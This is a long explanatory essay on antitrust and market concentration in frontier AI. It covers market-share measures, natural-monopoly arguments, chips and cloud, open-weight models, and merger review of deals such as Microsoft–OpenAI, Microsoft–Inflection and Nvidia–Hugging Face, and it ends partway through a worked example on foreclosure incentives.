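# Competition law and market concentration in frontier AI

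## Market power in chips, cloud computing and frontier models

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, limits what firms may do to reduce competition. Congress passed the first major US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, in 1890, when the concern was oil and railways. Authorities in the US, the UK, the EU and Asia now apply the same kind of law to advanced AI, where a few firms supply most of the chips, the computing power and the best models. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. They depend on a handful of suppliers, some of which own stakes in them or train competing models.

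The AI supply chain runs from chips through cloud computing and models to applications. Nvidia and its rivals design the processors that provide compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud install those processors in data centres and rent them out. Labs train models on that compute and sell access by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text. Other companies then build the models into products. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, the competition lawyers Stucke and Ezrachi describe a competitive chain as one with several rivals at each layer and no company active at more than one. The actual chain is far from this. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own search engine and office software.

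Vertical integration, which means operating at several layers, is lawful in itself and can lower prices. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for AI models, points out that an integrated firm avoids adding a separate markup at every stage. The legal concern is foreclosure, which means wholly or partly shutting rivals out from an input or from customers they need.

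### The legal questions

Four bodies of rules bear on these firms. One concerns agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits those that restrict competition, with an exception for agreements whose benefits reach consumers and outweigh the harm. (Whether safety agreements between labs need an exemption from such rules is a separate dispute.)

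The conduct of a single powerful firm falls under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation, and under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Neither law prohibits size itself. A firm may keep a position it won with a better product, but it can be liable for what it does to hold on to that position.

The main US provision on mergers is section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bars acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition (Chambers' practitioner guide *Merger Control 2026*, 2026). Authorities can therefore act before a merger causes harm.

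The newest rules apply to designated large platforms without any finding that they broke the law. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission designates "gatekeepers", which must follow a fixed list of duties. The Act as passed in 2022 lists cloud computing and virtual assistants among the services it covers, but not AI models. The UK equivalent is "strategic market status", which the Competition and Markets Authority can give to a firm with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. The Authority made its first designations in October 2025, for Google in search and for Apple and Google in mobile platforms.

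### Measuring power

Most of these rules depend on market power, the ability to profitably keep prices high or quality low for a lasting period. To look for it, an authority usually first defines the relevant market, the set of products and places that customers would switch between if one became worse or more expensive. The standard method is to imagine that one firm controls every product in a proposed market and raises prices by 5%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the proposed market is too narrow, and the authority adds the products they would switch to.

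How a court defines the market can decide a case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta holds a monopoly, largely because he found that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market. The FTC appealed in January 2026, according to Chambers.

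Once authorities have defined the market, they commonly measure its concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. In a hypothetical market where four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly would score 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms would score close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about 3.3 in this example.

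The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it issued with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2023, classifies a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. A merger is presumed unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30% of the market. The merging firms can rebut the presumption with evidence. The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the FTC's new chairman kept the guidelines in force, as Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect* reported. Chambers still described them as guiding merger review in July 2026.

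A merger raises the index by twice the product of the merging firms' shares. If the two smallest firms in the invented market merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, far over the limit. But if the leader, with 40%, bought a start-up with 1%, the index would rise by only 80 and no presumption would apply. This is a problem in AI, where a start-up with 1% of sales may have the next good idea.

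### Why shares mislead in the market for models

Market shares have been a poor guide to market power in frontier AI. They record past sales, while market power depends on what a firm could get away with in the future. The two are close in a cement market, but AI companies' positions have changed quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate for the end of 2023 that gave OpenAI 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, which was reselling OpenAI's models, 30%. Those two shares alone produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 2,421, or 4,761 if the partners are counted as a single firm, which is a question for merger law. The market looked settled by either number, yet by September 2024 fourteen companies had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular public ranking based on blind comparisons of two models' answers. The top model in that ranking had only about a 57% chance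 of beating the fifth.

A lead of that size gives a lab little power to raise prices, whatever its revenue was last year. Market shares can also understate market power. A lab with modest sales could have a model so much better than its rivals' that customers have no alternative, and its market share would take a year to reflect this. Entry barriers, switching costs and how long a lead lasts are better guides here than the index, though they are harder to reduce to one number.

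### The natural-monopoly argument

Rivalry among frontier model developers may be temporary. Korinek and Vipra argue that the market for frontier models is under growing pressure to become a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more could, like a town's water pipes.

1. Training a frontier model is a large fixed cost, which the lab pays before it serves any customer. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023.
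2. Serving one more request costs little by comparison, so the average cost falls as output grows.
3. One model can write code, edit text and give health advice, so a lab can spread the fixed cost over many industries.
4. Performance improves predictably with training compute. A lab that stops paying for more compute therefore falls behind, and spending on compute for frontier systems has roughly tripled each year.
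5. It follows that a market *of a given size* can support fewer and fewer labs.

As a hypothetical example, suppose training costs $5bn, each unit of service costs $1 to supply, and customers want 10bn units. If one firm serves everybody, the average cost is $1 + $5bn/10bn = $1.50. If two firms split the market equally, each must recover its own $5bn from 5bn units, so the average cost is $2.00. The total cost of supplying the same 10bn units is therefore $20bn with two firms, compared with $15bn with one.

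The cost advantage of having a single firm depends on the ratio of fixed costs to market size. If demand grew tenfold, to 100bn units, the average cost per unit would be $1.05 with one firm and $1.10 with two, and few people would object to paying the difference. If training costs also grew tenfold, the gap would return to fifty cents. Korinek and Vipra say they do not know whether demand or training costs will grow faster.

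Lower costs do not necessarily mean lower prices. A lone supplier with costs of $1.50 may charge $2.50, leaving buyers worse off than if two firms each charged $2.00. The example also assumes identical products, but labs can coexist by being good at different things.

The paper describes three further mechanisms that do not depend on training costs. Users stick with what they know, and user data helps improve the product, although network effects are weaker than in social media because nobody gains much when a friend joins ChatGPT. The third mechanism, which the paper calls an intelligence feedback loop, is more serious. A lab with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, and so pull further ahead. If this effect becomes strong enough, the market tips to one firm even where demand could have supported five.

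### What the OECD's figures show

The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, tracks an "economic frontier" of the models that perform best at each price. The number of developers on that frontier rose from 2 to 8 over three years. They include large technology firms and specialised labs from the US and China, and a place on the frontier typically lasts only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers counted by the OECD rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%, roughly halving each year.

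This is hard to reconcile with an existing natural monopoly, but it is weaker evidence against one that is still forming. A developer can be on the economic frontier with a cheap model of middling ability, whereas the cost argument concerns the most capable and expensive models. Growth from two to eight developers therefore does not mean that eight firms can afford the next big training run. Falling prices are ambiguous too, because a price index taken during a price war would look much like the OECD's. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms went through years of fierce, loss-making competition before a shake-out left one or two survivors, and in 2024 labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. The OECD itself also warns that AI agents use far more tokens for each task, so a lower price per token may not mean a lower cost per task.

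The figures do show that the market for models has been contestable, meaning that the threat of entry has disciplined incumbents. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three of the public ranking within 17 months of its founding. But in a textbook contestable market, an entrant can leave and get its money back. A failed training run can't be resold, so this kind of entry requires a backer who is prepared to lose billions.

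### Chips and cloud computing

In 2023, according to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market.

Figures for Nvidia's market share seem to conflict. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an August article on a Chinese business site, puts its share of AI accelerators at about 90% and its profit margin at 75%, some 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), from November, says that Nvidia supplies about 60% of AI computing power. The two figures most likely cover different markets. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, and these chips add to the world's computing power but are mostly left out of a count of chips offered for sale.

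Counting Google's chips in the market makes little difference to merger control, since a firm with a 60% share brings the HHI to at least 3,600 on its own, but it matters a good deal under section 2 of the Sherman Act. In *Alcoa* (1945), still the usual starting point, Judge Learned Hand thought a 90% share was enough for a monopoly and 60% was doubtful. Nvidia's lawyers would therefore want Google's chips included. Their argument is stronger than it used to be because Google has begun to sell its processors to outsiders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, names Anthropic as a customer in 2026.

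Cloud computing is less concentrated than its reputation suggests. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports shares of 26% for AWS, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google in the third quarter of 2026. Together with the shares of the smaller firms it lists, these give an HHI of about 1,350, well below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The three leaders' combined share had risen slightly to 63% a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but has since fallen to 61% as newcomers gained share. The newcomers include SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in 2026, and Anthropic, both now among the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure services.

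Those shares cover all business spending on cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and databases, but a lab training a model needs AI chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone held about a quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter, including rented capacity. Catching up with the owners is expensive, as *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts planned capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026.

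### How far open-weight models help

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Any hosting company can offer it, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. This limits what a lab can charge for a closed model. If hosts sell an open model at $1 a unit and a customer finds the closed one worth 50 cents more, the lab cannot charge that customer more than $1.50. The limit is low when open models are nearly as good, and it disappears for work that only the best closed model can do.

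The OECD says open development lowers the cost of entry and puts pressure on incumbents' prices, which seems right for most everyday uses. But the supply of open models depends on developers who are willing to pay for training and then give away the result. Meta could do this with its Llama models because it made its money from advertising. Its licence also excluded companies with over 700 million monthly users, as Korinek and Vipra note, which kept the models from rival social networks. A developer can't recall weights it has already released, but it can choose not to release its next models.

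Open weights limit the market power of AI labs but do little to limit that of Nvidia or the large cloud providers, because anyone who runs a free model still needs chips and a data centre. Free models may even strengthen these suppliers, since cheaper models lead to more use and so to more demand for compute.

### Safety rules as a barrier to entry

Some critics see safety regulation itself as a threat to competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now known as regulatory capture. The critics claim that leading AI labs welcome strict rules because they can afford to comply and newcomers can't. Their argument gained force in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable models. Later that year, the AI researcher Andrew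 Ng accused some large companies of stoking fear of AI to escape competition from open models. The OECD also lists lobbying and undue influence by dominant firms among the risks to competition.

In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up under the EU's proposed AI Act, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The estimate gives only an order of magnitude for frontier models, because it covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, for which the duties differ. The upper figure is about 0.3% of the $130 million spent on compute for Gemini Ultra, too little to deter a company that can afford such a training run. It is a large sum for a ten-person company selling hiring software, which suggests that the complaint about paperwork is stronger for application makers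 than for labs.

Defenders of frontier AI rules reply that many of the rules exempt small developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the EU's AI Act uses training compute to presume which general-purpose models belong in its strictest tier. These thresholds address the objection about cost fairly well, but they don't address the objection that licensing could shut out entrants or delay them by a year, harms that estimates of compliance costs don't include.

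Restricting open weights may have the larger effect on competition. Korinek and Vipra accept that if models become dangerous enough, releasing them openly would no longer be feasible. A rule against open release could be entirely justified, but it would still remove the main limit on closed labs' prices.

### Regulating frontier AI as a public utility

If competition failed, governments could treat frontier AI as they treat electricity or railways. Proposals for doing so fall into three levels of intervention, and each would need different facts to justify it.

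A duty not to discriminate between customers is the mildest option. US utility law requires utilities to charge similar customers the same price for similar service, and Korinek and Vipra see a case for extending the principle to AI models once being excluded from them would put a business at a great disadvantage. Their example is OpenAI's early release of GPT-4 to a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, ahead of their competitors. The duty makes sense, even without a monopoly, where customers have few substitutes and the supplier has a reason to discriminate, typically to favour its own downstream product. It would need an exception for safety, because a lab may have good grounds to give a model with dangerous abilities only to vetted users, though those grounds would be hard to distinguish from commercial ones.

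Separation of layers goes further and would bar a firm from, for example, both running a cloud and training frontier models. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), include it among the tools they would borrow from the regulation of networks and utilities. It suits cases in which the owner of a scarce input competes with its own customers and can disadvantage them in ways too subtle for a regulator to police, such as delivering chips more slowly. Separation would also lose whatever benefits integration had brought. Google's processors illustrate this risk, because the alternative to Nvidia that labs now buy was developed within an integrated company that was its own first customer.

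Price control has the most demanding requirements. In the invented example, a regulator would hold the single firm to $1.50, enough to recover the cost of training. This would work only if the firm had a lasting monopoly with no close open-weight substitute, the regulator could observe its costs, and the product stayed the same long enough to be priced. Models don't currently meet the last condition. Their quality-adjusted prices are halving every year, so a cap based on last year's costs would soon be far above the market price and have no effect. Chips have higher margins, but they are also scarce, and under a price cap buyers would have to wait for them unless supply grew. Price control can also encourage overinvestment. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that utilities that earn a permitted return on their capital have a reason to build too much of it, and for a frontier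 lab that capital would be compute.

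## When a partnership or hiring deal counts as a merger

Merger control stops firms from buying market power, while price regulation deals with market power they already have. To block a deal, an authority must first have jurisdiction, which usually requires that one company has gained some degree of control over another and that the businesses are above a certain size. It then considers whether the deal would harm competition, using measures such as market shares and the HHI.

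Merger law developed mainly around the purchase of whole companies. In large AI deals, a cloud company typically takes a minority stake in a lab alongside long contracts for compute, or it hires the lab's staff and leaves the company as a separate business. Much of the dispute has therefore been over whether these deals are mergers at all, and most never reached the stage where authorities assess harm to competition. Authorities in the UK, Germany and the EU all examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, and none of them ruled on whether it harmed competition.

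*Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, a 2024 decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), sets out three conditions for a deal to fall under UK merger control. Two businesses must have come under common ownership or control. The target's UK turnover must exceed £70 million, or the two businesses must together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. If the deal is already complete, the CMA must open any in-depth investigation within four months of completion or of the material facts becoming public, whichever is later. Parliament has since raised the turnover threshold to £100 million, from January 2025, and allowed the CMA to also review a purchase by a firm with a 33% share of supply and £350 million of UK turnover, even if the target's UK business doesn't compete with the buyer's.

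The threshold for treating a deal as a merger is lower in the US. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of part of a company's shares, and the government has no fixed deadline for challenging one. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors, acquired about forty years earlier, broke the law because it favoured du Pont as a supplier of paint and fabrics to the carmaker. A cloud company that owns a stake in a lab and sells it compute is in a similar position.

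### What the partnerships contain

The most detailed account of these deals is the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). It came out of a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC compel companies to answer written questions about their business even if it suspects no one of breaking the law. The FTC sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, in January 2024. The report lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

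Amazon and Google held non-voting shares. Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. The cloud companies also had rights to a share of the labs' revenue, which press reports suggested included the labs' direct sales of access to their models. Internal documents showed that at least some of the companies thought an outright takeover was possible later.

Cloud companies had several forms of influence over their partner labs. At least one had a right to be consulted, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years. Exclusivity terms varied, and in at least one partnership the lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.

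The labs also promised to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google, according to press reports that the FTC staff collected. The staff called this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the lab spends all of it on cloud services that cost $2.5 billion to provide. The investor has effectively paid $2.5 billion for its stake, while a pension fund would have paid $4 billion for the same stake. The cloud company can therefore outbid investors that have no data centres. It also has some protection if the lab fails, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself, as one of the companies noted internally.

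The staff raised three concerns about competition:

- A cloud company might limit compute for labs other than its partner, and the partnerships might concentrate scarce engineering talent in a few firms.
- Spending commitments, exclusivity terms and the work of moving to different chips could make it hard for a lab to change cloud provider.
- The cloud companies, which also build their own models, see technical and financial information that others do not. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

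The report did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally, and its staff wrote that measuring the effect on competition was beyond its scope. All five commissioners voted to publish it, but Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the part containing the three concerns. Ferguson (2025), *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argues that a quick study of three deals could not support predictions about the industry, and that readers should skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Three days later Ferguson became the agency's chairman.

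The criticism of the evidence is fair, because the staff had questioned only the parties to the deals, not their rivals or customers. But the concern about compute had some direct support, since one cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of processor time. The study couldn't establish whether the partnerships caused this or there were simply too few chips. Ferguson did not regard the deals as harmless either, and wanted the FTC to make sure that large incumbents don't control AI innovators to blunt a competitive threat.

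### Microsoft and OpenAI

UK law recognises three levels of control. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing proposals. *De facto* control is the ability to determine that policy, and legal control requires a controlling interest. A rise from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment, of $1 billion, in 2019. The CMA did not investigate then because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK, and by 2023 the deadline for reviewing that investment had long passed. It could act only if Microsoft's influence had since increased to *de facto*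 control.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no right to appoint a director. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced Altman's return to OpenAI but had not driven it. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before it became public. It then hired him and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Without that support he might not have returned, but most of the staff had also threatened to resign.

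Compute gave Microsoft more leverage. It had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years while OpenAI's demand was growing rapidly, and the authority found that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025, however, Microsoft exchanged much of its exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity and allowed OpenAI to build data centres with others. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, but OpenAI had still found new investors, made a deal with Apple and launched products that competed with Microsoft's.

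In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not set its policy. It concluded that no new merger had taken place, so it had no jurisdiction. It added that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the government's push for growth had "defanged" the CMA, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*. The published reasoning fits the legal test, but the test allows an investor that gains influence while a lab is too small to attract attention to build on it for years. The CMA gets another chance to review the relationship only if the investor crosses a threshold that the CMA itself says is not a bright line. The inquiry may still have had some effect. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat and some control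 over OpenAI's compute while the case was open, though OpenAI's need for more capacity would be enough to explain the change in compute.

The German competition authority had closed its own examination in November 2023. It found that OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft gained influence over it, so German merger control did not apply. The European Commission concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. Under EU merger law, a deal counts only if the investor can exercise decisive influence, and material influence is not enough. In the US, the 6(b) study remains the fullest official examination of the partnership. The press reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, but that investigation concerns the company's conduct more than its investments.

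The partnership has loosened further since the UK decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth about $135 billion, and gave up its right of first refusal on compute. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence, which runs to 2032, non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud. Under UK guidance, a shareholding above 25% is likely to confer material influence by itself. Microsoft already had material influence, so the new stake alone would not give the CMA a new case.

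### Anthropic and Inflection

The CMA investigated three other large deals in 2024. Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic gave it the right to be consulted on significant business issues and to receive early notice of any bid for the company, so that it could make a counteroffer. Google held non-voting shares and convertible debt in Anthropic, supplied it with cloud computing and advised it on some business decisions, according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*. The third deal was Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, which developed the chatbot Pi.

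| Deal | Question | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | Did Amazon gain material influence over a large enough business? | No jurisdiction, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the combined share of supply was below 25%. The CMA left influence undecided. |
| Google–Anthropic | Did Google gain material influence? | No jurisdiction, November 2024 | Google's shares, compute and distribution did not give it material influence. Anthropic's UK turnover was also too low. |
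| Microsoft–Inflection | Can hiring a team and licensing its technology be a merger? | Jurisdiction, then clearance, September 2024 | The team and its know-how counted as a business, but Inflection had little presence in the UK. |

Only the Inflection deal reached the second gate, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It was an acqui-hire, a deal in which a large firm hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology. In March 2024 Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI, and much of the team followed. Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models, which gave Inflection money to repay its investors. Inflection kept its name, its technology and a few employees, and shifted to serving businesses.

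The CMA focused on whether the activity continued under a new owner. Its *Summary of phase 1 decision* explains that a business can consist of employees and their know-how, where these allow a particular activity to continue. The law firm Linklaters notes in *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* that the authority gave considerable weight to the transfer of the core team, combined with access to Inflection's intellectual property. The authority went further in a passage quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger*, saying that its merger powers may cover hiring a skilled team "even without further assets". That makes sense in a field where a model goes out of date within months and the people who can build its successor are worth more than the model.

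Two other deals followed the same pattern. In June 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive and several other staff of Adept, which was building AI agents, and reportedly paid $330 million for a licence. In August Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI and rehired its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who became one of three people leading work on Gemini.

US notification rules can miss such deals. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report purchases of voting shares or assets above a certain value ($133.9 million in 2026) and to wait, normally for 30 days, before completing them. Hiring people does not count as buying an asset. Taking a non-exclusive licence generally does not either, because the start-up can still use the technology and license it to others. Non-voting shares like those in Anthropic are also exempt until the holder converts them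 into voting ones. The agencies can still sue under section 7 over a deal that nobody had to report, but they may learn of it only from press reports after the staff have moved.

US investigators have looked into such deals anyway. In mid-2024 the press reported that the FTC was investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection and asking about Amazon's with Adept. In May 2025 it reported that the Justice Department was looking at Google's deal with Character.AI. In 2026 the department also examined Nvidia's agreement to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and hire its engineers, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting. Nvidia had made that deal in December 2025, at a reported price of about $20 billion. A case against it would let a US court decide whether a licence and job offers can together amount to an acquisition.

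### Deals below the EU's thresholds

The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU and the deal meets other conditions. Many AI start-ups have almost no turnover there. To review deals involving them, the Commission turned to Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer deals to it. In 2021 it began accepting referrals from countries that had no power to review the deal under their own laws, starting with the purchase of the cancer-test company Grail by Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines.

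The EU's highest court ended that practice in *Illumina* on 3 September 2024. The Commission cannot accept such a referral from a national authority that lacks the power to examine the deal under its own law, as Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition* explains. Within weeks, the judgment led seven member states to withdraw their requests for the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

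Countries could still refer a deal to the Commission if national law let them review it, and several had introduced powers to "call in" small deals. Italy used its power on Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers get more work out of their AI chips. Run:ai's revenues were negligible, according to a Commission statement reproduced in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. Italy referred the deal to the Commission, which accepted the case in October 2024 and cleared the purchase in December.

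Nvidia sued anyway. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025), it argues that a referral based on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" breaches the *Illumina* judgment and the principle of legal certainty, and that Italy made its request too late. Boyce's *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in March 2026, judges of the EU's General Court asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts. The ruling is due on 16 December 2026. The clearance will stand either way, but a win on the first argument would end referrals based on such call-in powers, which replaced the kind *Illumina* ruled out, while a win on timing alone would matter much less.

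The judgment will come while authorities are examining a far larger purchase. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining staff, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). The site hosts over three million models and has more than 18 million developers as users, according to the same article. Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*), so the price is about 86 times revenue. The company is too small for an automatic EU review.

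The US rules look at the value of the deal, so size is no obstacle to a review there. The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The inquiry runs alongside an older investigation of Nvidia's wider conduct. By late October the department had made no public "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

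European regulators are also scrutinising Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to rival chips and clouds, Bologa reports, and ten civil society groups have asked them to investigate. An authority can make that promise a binding condition of approval only if it has the power to review the deal. A member state with that power could still refer the deal to the European Commission. Germany, for instance, can review purchases worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations there. If the court rejects Italy's call-in, though, fewer member states will be able to refer deals this way.

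### The case against wider review

Start-up investors usually get their money back by selling the company, since few start-ups reach the stock market. If authorities delay or block those sales, the expected return falls and investors put in less money at the start. An investor who requires a return of 20% a year would value a $300 million sale at $250 million if it came a year late. Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov found in *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World* (2017) that venture investment tends to rise after merger activity rises. This fits the account above, but good economic times could also encourage both.

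Blocking partnerships could also reduce competition, because the money often creates a competitor. Amazon said that its investment in Anthropic was "helping to spur entry and competition", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. Amazon has an interest in saying so, but one of the companies in the FTC study made a similar point internally, describing such partnerships as an important way for developers to get enough compute. If authorities had blocked these deals, Google and Microsoft might now face fewer independent labs.

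The opposing concern is "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a start-up to shut it down. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the pharmaceutical acquisitions it studied were of this kind. If AI is at all similar, most purchases of start-ups are harmless in this respect and a general ban would be poor policy. The estimate doesn't cover a buyer that keeps the product running but steers it towards the buyer's own chips or cloud, which is the concern about Hugging Face.

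The loss to start-ups also depends on the kind of review. A duty to report acqui-hires and wait 30 days would cost the investor in the example less than $5 million on a $300 million sale, and regulators would rarely investigate further if the buyer had no market power. Call-in powers are harder to defend because the seller of a company with no revenue may not know, when it signs, which country will call in the deal for review or when. A buyer will also pay less if it may have to wait a year to own the company.

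## How control of chips, cloud or distribution can shut out rivals

A company can also shut out rivals without making an acquisition. If it owns the data centres that a competing lab rents, it can refuse to rent to the lab, raise the price or put the lab at the back of the queue, which are forms of input foreclosure. If it controls the phone or office software through which people reach a chatbot, it can give its own chatbot the best position, which is a form of customer foreclosure.

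### Ability, incentive and effect

The European Commission's 2008 guidelines on vertical mergers set out three tests, and the UK and US authorities take much the same approach.

- Ability: could the firm hurt the rival by withholding the input? It could not if the rival can rent similar compute elsewhere at a similar price.
- Incentive: would the firm make more money by withholding it than by selling it?
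- Effect: would customers end up with higher prices or worse products? The loss of one lab out of eight might make little difference to them.

The FTC relied on this kind of reasoning in December 2021, when it sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals also license. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

The incentive test compares what a company would lose by refusing to supply a rival with what it would gain from customers who switch. In an invented example, a cloud company that also trains models earns 30 on each unit of compute it sells to a rival lab, and each of the lab's customers uses one unit. Refusing to supply the lab costs the company 30 per customer. A customer who switches to the company's own model still needs one unit of compute, so the company gains 80: 30 from the compute and 50 from the model. Refusal is therefore profitable only if more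 than 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5% of the lab's customers switch to the company, or at least 38 out of 100.

Scarcity can change this result. If other buyers are waiting for the same chips at the same price, the company can sell them the capacity it withholds from a rival. Refusing the rival then costs the company nothing, and is profitable if it wins the company even a few customers.

Ownership stakes also affect the incentive to cut off a rival. Suppose the company has no model of its own but owns a fifth of a partner lab, which earns the 50 per customer. The company gains only 30 + 10 = 40 for each customer who moves to the partner, so cutting off the partner's rival pays only if more than 75% switch. A stake in the rival makes cutting it off less profitable. If the company trains its own model but owns a fifth of the lab it might cut off, refusal costs it 40 per customer instead of 30, and the threshold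 rises from 37.5% to 50%.

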